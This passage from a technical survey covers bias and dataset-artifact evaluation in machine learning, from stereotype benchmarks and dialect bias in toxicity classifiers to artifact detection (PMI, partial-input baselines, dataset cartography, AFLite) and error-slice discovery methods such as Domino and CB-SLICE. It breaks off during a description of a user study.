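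| Benchmark | No flaws found | No flaws, or only errors of language and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough to find the answer | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, world knowledge needed | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The title refers to a StereoSet example that starts with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon, followed by a choice between two sentences about an exchange student. The dataset classifies this as a test of racial stereotypes. A pair in CrowS-Pairs contrasts a Scottish horse with an American one. A model's preference in such cases is not evidence of prejudice against anyone. The last column of the table shows that correcting spelling, grammar and similar inconsistencies would make few of the pairs usable.

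Some of the flaws Blodgett and colleagues counted were minor, such as awkward phrasing, so a flawed pair may still be somewhat informative. HateCheck also had a better quality check, in which annotators confirmed almost all of the intended answers. This is evidence that the answers are right, but not that the cases represent the hate people meet online.

Even well-formed pairs need a control. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tested 28 language models on sentences with no words that lean towards either gender. They scored each word w by how often it appears near "she" and "he" in a large collection of training text:

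δ(w) = log( Pr(w | she) / Pr(w | he) )

They defined δ as a difference between two measures of association, which simplifies to this ratio. They chose 500 words with scores near zero, had ChatGPT write sentences containing them, and then removed any sentence with a word whose score was too far from zero. Each remaining sentence had a "he" version and a "she" version. They counted a model as neutral if it assigned neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.

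The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences. Of the 28 models, 22 preferred "We appreciate that he's here" to the same sentence with "she". Removing sentences with gender-related words from WinoBias and Winogender made little difference to the results for most models. A preference for "he" in a sentence about an engineer is therefore weak evidence of a stereotype about engineers unless the evaluator also knows which pronoun the model prefers in unrelated sentences.

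These preferences may not all be bias. A word has a score of zero if it is equally common near both pronouns, even if "he" is much more common than "she". A model that accurately reproduced such text would favour "he" and fail the test. But pronoun frequency can't explain all the results, because the models leaned in different directions. On the shortest generated sentences, Mixtral favoured "he" far more often than "she", while MPT 30B did the opposite.

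### Bias with no identity term

A filter can treat Black writers badly without reacting to any mention of Black people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. Speakers of African American English, a dialect common among African Americans, understand the first sentence as harmless.

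Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets and used a statistical model to infer each tweet's dialect from its words. One classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English "offensive", compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. The other classifier wrongly labelled tweets "abusive" at rates of 26.0% and 4.5% respectively. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found evidence of bias against the same dialect in classifiers trained on five datasets.

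The real gap in false positives may be wider than these figures suggest, because they depend on raters' labels, which can be wrong. If raters label a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier does too, the classifier's error counts as a correct answer. Sap and colleagues found that raters react to dialect. When they asked crowd workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". The share fell to 33.1% when they told workers the dialect and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race.

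They then ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey. The average probability it gave to the label "offensive" was 20.0% for tweets by African American authors and 13.5% for tweets by white authors, a ratio of about 1.5. The often-quoted factor of two comes from the comparison by inferred dialect. The survey respondents' tweets had no toxicity labels, so comparing the two groups assumes that their tweets were equally offensive on average.

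Swapping identity terms can't reveal dialect bias, because the dialect stays the same in every version of the sentence. A classifier could score "I am a Black man" and "I am a white man" identically and still flag harmless posts by Black writers five times as often as those by white writers. HateCheck's reclaimed slurs come closest to testing for this bias, but dialect also involves grammar and everyday vocabulary. The identity annotations in Civil Comments can't reveal it either, because they record whom a comment mentions rather than who wrote it.

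A challenge set of sentence pairs in African American English and a second dialect would measure bias against African American English. Estimating the effect on Black users would also require knowing how often they write in it, because many African Americans use it only sometimes or not at all. Among the surveyed authors, the correlation between inferred dialect and self-reported race was only 0.21.

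### From benchmark scores to bias in use

Language models generate text as well as classify it, which adds another difference between how they are tested and how they are used. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three standard tests of stereotypes about gender and occupation with three realistic tasks. The tests included WinoBias and a measure of whether a model follows a phrase like "accountant is" with male or female words. In the realistic tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English.

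In one study of seven models, the model that scored as least biased on the standard tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. Results on one realistic task also mostly failed to predict results on another, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still produce skewed user profiles. With only seven models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. A developer choosing between a few models would need a stronger correlation than that.

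These results are only indirect evidence about toxicity filters. HateCheck tests a filter on the same task it performs in use, classifying text, and only the texts differ, whereas WinoBias tests a language model on a puzzle that few users would set it. A challenge set for classifiers should therefore predict behaviour in use better than most tests of language models do, although the results for Perspective show that it can still be misleading.

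Later work has found similar problems. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked the same language models with several widely used methods and got different rankings. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can recognise bias. Llama2-7B-Chat was highly accurate at identifying biased content in BBQ, a popular set of questions about stereotypes, but it also called more than 90% of the unbiased content biased. Testing it only on biased content would have made it seem to understand bias. Yang and colleagues also found that the way benchmarks pose questions often leads models to choose evasive answers that ignore the context.

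One response is to make the questions more realistic. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests for their limited variety and fixed answers. It presents a method for generating open-ended questions and a human-checked benchmark, CAB. Its questions are closer to what users ask, but the method is designed to find questions that elicit bias, so the share of biased answers on CAB does not estimate how often users receive biased answers.

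## Finding dataset artifacts without identity labels

Challenge sets reveal only the problems that somebody thought to test for. An evaluator can instead search a classifier's training data for patterns that predict the label suspiciously well, without knowing in advance what those patterns will be. This requires task labels, such as toxic or harmless, but no record of anyone's demographic group.

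### Words that predict the label

The simplest method counts how often each word occurs with each label. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used to train their toxicity classifier, "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments are toxic. If the same holds for the training comments, then

Pr(toxic | "gay") = Pr("gay" | toxic) Pr(toxic) / Pr("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576

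About 58% of the comments with the word are therefore toxic, six times the overall rate. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio:

PMI(word, label) = log₂( Pr(label | word) / Pr(label) )

The PMI of "gay" is log₂(6), or about 2.6, and that of a word unrelated to toxicity would be 0. PMI does not account for the amount of evidence, so a word that occurs only once, in a toxic comment, has a PMI of 3.4 and would rank above "gay".

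Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a z-statistic instead:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

Here p̂ is the share of examples with the word that have the label, p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, and n is the number of examples with the word. About 639 of the 127,820 training comments contain "gay". With the overall toxic rate as p₀, z is 0.48/0.0117, or about 41. The same calculation for other terms gives:

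| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Toxic, among comments with the word | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% | 2.6 | 41 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% | 2.0 | 16 |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% | 2.3 | 11 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The published shares are rounded, so the results for rare words are rough. "Queer" has a higher PMI than "homosexual" but a lower z, because fewer comments contain it. Testing thousands of words produces false alarms, so Gardner and colleagues divide their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words. With a vocabulary of 28,000, a word needs a z of about 5 to count as an artifact. The z for "black" is far lower, perhaps partly because the word also appears in phrases like "black car" and "black hole".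 Yet Borkan and colleagues found that Jigsaw's toxicity classifiers were especially biased on real comments that mention Black people.

### Which correlations are artifacts

Gardner and colleagues argue that when a task requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. For example, "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a reader doesn't judge a film review by that word alone. The researchers call a task a competency problem if each label is equally likely given any single word.

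Real datasets depart from this ideal because the people who create them have habits. Gardner and colleagues model a habit as rejection. A writer thinks of an example, and if it combines a certain word with the "wrong" label, discards it with probability r and thinks of another. If there are two labels, the share of examples with the word that have the favoured label is then

p = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.1, this is 52.6% instead of 50%. The expected z is about 0.5 if the word occurs 100 times and 5.3 if it occurs 10,000 times. Larger datasets therefore contain more detectable artifacts even if the writers' habits are the same, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove them.

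Applied literally to toxicity, this definition sets p₀ to 0.5. The z for "gay" then drops from 41 to 3.8, while common words such as "the" count as strong artifacts because most comments are harmless. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that the definition also works if it only requires the label to be independent of the word. Setting p₀ to the overall rate of toxic comments tests for this independence.

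His main objection is that correlation alone isn't enough to identify an artifact. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which changes to the text should leave the label unchanged, and counting words and labels doesn't provide that knowledge.

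*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes kinds of spurious features using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a word in an example would change the example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would change that label to the first example's. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" is often necessary to make one sentence contradict another, but it is rarely sufficient.

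Identity terms can be either irrelevant or necessary to a sentence's toxicity. The word "gay" is irrelevant in "I am a gay man" but necessary in "That's so gay". Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt the model's performance.

Testing single words also misses combinations. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example training set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no word counts as an artifact. A model can still memorise the pairs and then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Testing pairs of words would detect this, but the same problem occurs with longer phrases. If a developer balanced every combination up to the length of the longest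 text, the data would contain nothing for a model to learn.

### Partial-input baselines

In some tasks, the answer should require every part of a multi-part input. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67% of SNLI, a large inference dataset, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common answer.

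The clues came from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a premise, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. "Cat" predicts contradiction, probably because many of the premises describe dogs. The workers' instructions included an example with "animals" and "outdoors", and both words came to predict that the hypothesis follows from the premise.

To build a partial-input baseline, researchers choose one part of the input, delete the rest from the training and test data, and then train and test a new model on what remains. High accuracy shows that the dataset contains an artifact but doesn't identify it. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a second classifier used word features to predict which hypotheses a hypothesis-only model would classify with high confidence, and it was more than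 78% accurate. The words that the hypothesis-only model most strongly associated with contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

A dataset can contain artifacts even if a model that sees only part of each input has low accuracy. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, chosen so that the two together determine the answer but neither does alone. A model that sees both sentences can get every answer right from the code words, but they don't help a model that sees only one sentence. Real datasets contain weaker artifacts of this kind. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised a model's accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%, although a noun such as "camera" shouldn't help anyone judge whether "The young boy is crying" is a contradiction.

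*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which suggests that text from different models contains some of the same artifacts. Using several models to write training data may therefore not remove the artifacts.

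An evaluator can test whether identity terms alone predict the labels in a toxicity dataset by deleting every other word. Zhou, Sap and colleagues tried this in a 2021 study of toxic tweets, using harmless terms such as "gay" and "Muslim". Their classifier reached 63% accuracy, about the same as labeling every tweet harmless. The terms occur in only 4.4% of the training tweets, so even a strong association with toxicity would hardly have affected the overall accuracy.

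### Dataset cartography

The methods so far look for words or parts of the input. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, instead examine how a model learns each training example. Training usually takes several passes through the data, called epochs. After each one, they record the probability that the model gives to the example's label. Over E epochs, with pₑ the probability after epoch e,

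confidence μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ

variability σ = √( (1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)² )

Here are three invented comments:

| Probability of the given label after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.27 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

Plotting every example by its confidence and variability gives a map of the dataset. If the word "gay" predicts toxicity, a crude insult containing it should be easy to learn, because the artifact predicts the correct label. A harmless comment containing the word is more likely to be ambiguous or hard to learn. The map may therefore help find harmless comments that a biased classifier would flag, without a list of identity terms.

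Labelling mistakes end up in the hard region too. Swayamdipta and colleagues deliberately changed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, and the model's confidence on those examples fell. They used this drop in confidence to train a detector of wrong labels, then ran it on the original data. Two of them relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. They found that 67% of the examples the detector had marked were mislabelled or too ambiguous to judge, compared with 13% of the others.

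Low confidence is harder to interpret in toxicity data. On SNLI, it often coincided with disagreement among annotators, and people disagree about toxicity more often than about inference. A hard comment may be an exception to an artifact, mislabeled by the raters, or one that Black and white raters judge differently.

Swayamdipta and colleagues also used the map to choose training data. A model trained on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande scored 87.6% on a separately collected set of puzzles, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on everything and 83.9% for one trained on the easiest third. Some easy examples are still necessary, because models trained on only the most ambiguous 17% learned nothing. Gardner and colleagues later checked the ambiguous part of SNLI and found far fewer words correlated with the labels than in a random sample of the same size.

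### Adversarial filtering

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes examples that a simple model finds too predictable. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), the paper that introduced the puzzles. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, explain and test it more fully. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small random part of the data, set that part aside, and use the model to convert each remaining example into a list of numbers.
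2. Split the remaining examples at random, train a linear classifier on one side and predict the labels on the other. Do this many times with different splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of predictions that were correct when the example was held out of training.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
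5. Return to step 2, and stop when too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

A comment held out in 20 splits and classified correctly in 18 has a score of 0.9, so it would be eligible for removal at a threshold of 0.75. Each round requires new classifiers because removing examples changes which patterns predict the label.

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI from 550,000 training examples down to 92,000. The language model RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, whereas it fell only to 88.3% when they cut the training data to the same size at random. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filtering had removed many of the known artifacts, though no one had specified them.

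But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that AFLite discards some examples that are simply easy. It removed many typical pictures of monarch butterflies from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept unusual ones, such as a cocoon. An example may be predictable because it contains an artifact or because it is a clear case of its category.

Removing examples can also create artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears only with the other two answers and predicts those instead. Similarly, a filter that removed most of the insults containing "gay" could teach a classifier to miss other insults that contain it.

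### Filtering toxic tweets

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested whether these filters reduce bias. They used 86,000 tweets, about 32,000 of them labelled toxic. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on all the training tweets, a random third, a third chosen by AFLite, and thirds from each region of the data map.

The filters used no identity information, but the evaluation did. Zhou and colleagues searched for 26 patterns to find harmless mentions of minority identities, and inferred from each tweet's wording whether it was in African American English (AAE). They also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their race. The correlations below are measured in the training data, between the toxic label and either an identity term or AAE. The percentages are the shares of tweets that each classifier flagged.

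| Training tweets | Identity terms, correlation | Harmless tweets with identity terms | AAE, correlation | Harmless tweets in AAE | Tweets by Black authors | Tweets by white authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.045 | 10.2% | 0.41 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Random third | 0.035 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| AFLite | 0.043 | 11.3% | 0.36 | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| Ambiguous | 0.013 | 7.4% | 0.30 | 16.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
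| Hard to learn | 0.008 | 6.3% | 0.29 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Easy to learn | 0.077 | 5.9% | 0.53 | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% |

AFLite hardly changed the correlation with identity terms and didn't reduce the errors on harmless tweets that contain them. The hard third did better on both, and it also gave the lowest rate of errors on harmless AAE tweets among the filters. Yet its classifier still flagged tweets by Black authors 1.8 times as often as those by white authors, slightly more than the ratio of 1.7 without filtering. (This again assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.)

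Identity terms correlated most strongly with toxicity in the easy third, but the classifier trained on it made the fewest errors on harmless tweets with those terms. That classifier was also worse overall at judging tweets with identity terms. For AAE, the correlation was again strongest in the easy third, and its classifier made the most errors. The strength of a correlation in the data therefore predicted errors poorly for identity terms and better for dialect.

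Some of these comparisons rest on few tweets. The published percentages are consistent with a test set containing 293 harmless tweets with identity terms, so the unfiltered classifier wrongly flagged about 30 of them and the one trained on hard tweets flagged about 18. If the two results came from independent samples, the margin of error on the four-point difference would be 4.4 points. A separate measure, for slurs and reclaimed terms, appears to use only 14 harmless tweets.

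Zhou and colleagues also listed features in advance and trained classifiers to rely less on them. When they targeted swear words, errors on harmless swearing fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but errors on harmless identity mentions rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. A developer who measured only the errors on swearing would miss this increase and consider the method a success.

Filtering probably left so much bias because some of the labels are themselves biased. Sap and colleagues had found that raters react to dialect, so Zhou and colleagues tried changing labels. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labelled AAE tweets in the English more typical of white users. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets, and on average the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50.

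Relabelling reduced errors on harmless AAE tweets to 12.7% and narrowed the gap between Black and white authors from 5.4 points to 3.7. No filter did as well on either measure. But the method worked because the researchers already knew dialect was the problem. They also warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, partly because its training data probably contained little AAE.

### Gender artifacts in photographs

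Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for visual patterns that correlate with gender in COCO and OpenImages, two widely used photograph collections. They trained models to predict whether a photograph showed someone labelled male or female, then removed parts of the images to see what the models could do without. Unlike the other methods, this requires identity labels, which came from captions or annotators' perceptions. These are the AUCs for COCO, where 0.5 is guessing:

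| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.93 |
| List of labelled objects, such as skateboards and handbags | 0.75 |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 0.75 |
| Background, with a rectangle covering the person | 0.71 |
| Average red, green and blue of the photograph | 0.58 |

Average colour probably predicts gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. Covering people to hide their gender therefore leaves much of that information in place. Meister and colleagues also examined a method that learns which pixels to remove, and 77% of the pixels it removed were in the background. Some of that background may be needed to recognise objects.

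These AUCs don't measure fairness. Meister and colleagues state that a model trained for another task may never use the artifacts, and that using them doesn't necessarily harm anyone. A system that detects skateboards could be equally accurate for men and women even though far more men than women in its training data have skateboards.

*Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) examines the labels that an image classifier predicts, so its method needs neither correct answers nor human identity labels. It compares several association measures and recommends normalised PMI, which divides the PMI of two labels by −log₂ of the probability that they occur together. The result ranges from −1, if the labels never occur together, to 1, if neither occurs without the other.

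Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 photographs, applying "woman" to 2,000, "man" to 3,000 and "cooking" to 400. If "cooking" occurs with "woman" on 160 and with "man" on 80, the normalised PMI is 0.17 for women and −0.08 for men. The gap of 0.25 shows that the classifier associates cooking with women, but that may accurately describe the photographs. The paper leaves open how well the measure would agree with fairness metrics that use correct answers. Meister and colleagues' results suggest a further difficulty. If the classifier predicts "woman" partly from the presence of a kitchen, "woman" and "cooking" will occur together even in photographs of men.

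### From an artifact to an error

A pattern in the training data matters only if the classifier uses it. To test whether models use such patterns, Gardner and colleagues gave them single words as input. A model trained on SNLI gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most strongly correlated with it than for the 50 least correlated. For a model trained on a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2 points. Single words are unnatural inputs, however, and a model may rely on them less in a full sentence.

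*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested models on examples that a hypothesis-only model had classified correctly, after editing the premise so that the correct answer changed. Models trained on both sentences could follow the new premise even when the hypothesis still pointed to the old answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a similar check to systems that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a misleading cue within the record of the agent's actions but leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. Dixon and colleagues used template sentences to test the effect of the word "gay" and confirmed that their classifier had learned to associate it with toxicity.

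Someone also has to recognise which artifacts concern a group of people. The words most strongly correlated with the neutral label in SNLI are "for" and "to", which don't suggest any group. "Gay" is easy to spot in a list of suspicious words. AAE is harder to spot because it involves grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary, and AFLite and the data map return examples without explanations. Zhou and colleagues could connect their results to dialect only because they had a model that estimates it. A reviewer unfamiliar with AAE could read hundreds of the easy tweets and see only rude language, as the original raters did.

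## Grouping a model's errors to find affected subgroups

An evaluator can also look for what a classifier's mistakes have in common. Slice discovery automates this search. It takes a trained classifier and a set of examples with correct answers, usually from outside the training data, and returns slices, which are subsets of the examples on which the classifier makes unusually many errors. It needs no group labels, and nobody has to guess beforehand which groups the classifier performs badly on. A person then looks through each slice and describes it, for example as "blond men".

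### How Domino works

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, present a method that later work often uses as a standard of comparison. It has three steps.

The first step converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. Domino uses models such as CLIP, which also embed text, so a photograph of a dog gets an embedding close to that of the phrase "a dog".

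The second step forms the slices with a mixture model. This model treats the data as a mixture of slices, each with its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions. Domino chooses the slices that maximise

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ is its correct label, ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction and Sⱼ is slice j. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the content.

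A high γ makes Domino group mistakes together even when their content differs somewhat. Suppose a filter has flagged a harmless comment that could belong to either of two equally large slices, A and B. In both slices, 90% of the comments are harmless, but the filter flags 10% of the comments in A and 60% of those in B. The comment's embedding is ten times as probable in A as in B. If γ is 0, only the content counts, and the comment has a 9% chance of belonging to B. If γ is 1, B's flag rate, which is six times A's, also counts, and the chance rises to 0.6/(1 + 0.6), or 37.5%. At Domino's default of 10, it is practically 100%.

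Domino keeps the slices in which predictions and correct labels differ most. In the third step, it describes each slice by averaging the slice's embeddings, subtracting the average for its most common class, and picking the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, Domino might describe a slice of birds photographed against the sky only as "bird".

### The benchmark of constructed slices

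To measure how often such methods succeed, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed classifiers with known weaknesses. They built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, using existing annotations to define each slice. There are three kinds of slice:

- In a rare slice, a subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- In a correlation slice, the label correlates with some other attribute, and the classifier fails where the correlation breaks.
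- In a noisy slice, a subclass has more wrong labels than the rest of the data.

The usual score is precision at 10. Each known slice is compared with every discovered slice by counting how many of the discovered slice's ten most typical members belong to the known slice. The highest count, divided by ten, is the score for that known slice, and the overall score is the average over the known slices. If the highest counts for two known slices are eight and five, precision at 10 is 0.65.

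Taking the best match favours methods that return many slices. Suppose a known slice makes up a tenth of the data. Among 20 random groups of ten examples, there is a 77% chance that at least one contains three or more members of that slice, which gives a score of at least 0.3.

Domino recovered 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first described the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of slice. But on correlation slices, which most resemble the bias that identity terms cause in toxicity filters, its mixture model did worse than a baseline that only sorts examples by correct label and prediction. For that kind of bias, reading a filter's false positives may work as well as clustering them.

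### How other methods differ

GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters the examples within each class by the classifier's internal representation of them, then retrains the classifier to do well on the worst cluster. This raised accuracy on the worst subclass by up to 22 points without subclass labels. *The Spotlight* (2021) searches the same kind of representation for a compact region with many errors. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced PlaneSpot in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. PlaneSpot compresses the representation to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence, clusters the examples, and ranks the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors.

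These methods encourage slices to be coherent, meaning that their members share something a person could name, but they don't measure coherence directly. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure that needs no group labels. They link each example to its nearest neighbours and count the links that stay inside the slice:

compactness = (1/|S|) Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in S

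where qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. If an average of six of each member's ten nearest neighbours are also in the slice, its compactness is 6. Their algorithm, MCSD, gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the classifier's loss on the example (how wrong its prediction is) and λ sets the importance of compactness. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small. On 886 settings from Domino's benchmark, precision at 10 was as follows, in per cent:

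| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reverses the order of the steps. A GPT model first proposes attributes, such as lighting or background, and tags every image with them. The program then measures accuracy on each slice, a group of at least ten images that share a combination of tags. Every slice therefore has a description, but the method produces many slices. For photographs of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 slices on which one classifier's accuracy was at least 20 points below its average. Some of these slices probably qualified by chance. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, its accuracy would be that low on about 5% of random groups of ten images.

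*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) requires a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then derives its answer from them alone. The method finds the concepts that most influenced the wrong answers, clusters the mistakes by their scores on those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that define it. In one cluster, the model mistook land birds for water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" in the data were water birds.

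Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets with known weaknesses. These are the precision-at-10 scores for one version of the concept bottleneck model:

| Dataset | Known groups | Spotlight | GEORGE | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
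| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | Two kinds of digit pair | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE has an advantage here because it clusters only mistakes. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the images, and the classifier gets 20% of that group wrong but only 1% of the rest. The group then accounts for about half of all mistakes, so even a random sample of mistakes would score about 0.5. CB-SLICE also needs concept labels to train the model, and an evaluator who lacks demographic labels may well lack these too. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the concept labels covered 39 attributes, including hair colour and makeup.

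### Grading on groups that are already known

All these scores depend on groups that are already annotated. Evaluators need slice discovery for groups without labels, but finding one can't improve a method's benchmark score. If a method found that a classifier fails on photographs of people in wheelchairs, in a dataset with no wheelchair label, the discovery would count as a miss. Eyuboglu and colleagues recognised part of this problem and, in some settings, simulated a classifier whose errors outside the known slice were random, so there was probably nothing else to find. This made the scores easier to interpret, but it also made the test less realistic.

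Rankings also change with the benchmark. PlaneSpot came last in Yu and colleagues' comparison, but Plumb and colleagues found it competitive with and often better than earlier methods on synthetic images with weaknesses they had built in. GEORGE slightly outscored CB-SLICE on the cats and dogs but did far worse on the birds. A precision of 0.92 on CelebA is therefore weak evidence about how often CB-SLICE would find an unannotated group in another dataset.

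More annotation helps, but it cannot make up for missing data. *GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a benchmark with expert annotations for tasks such as object detection, but notes that slice discovery is limited by the coverage and bias of the data it searches. If a test set has only three photographs of people in wheelchairs, no method can establish that a classifier fails on such photographs in general.

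### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A slice is useful only if someone can work out from it what is wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning could do this. The researchers trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its results for aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each tool produced 20 slices, and the researchers made 20 groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison.

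Each participant saw 12 of these 60 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at 20 photographs with the model's errors marked and wrote a hypothesis about where the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". They also selected the photographs that fitted their hypothesis. Three people reviewed each group, which made 180 hypotheses.

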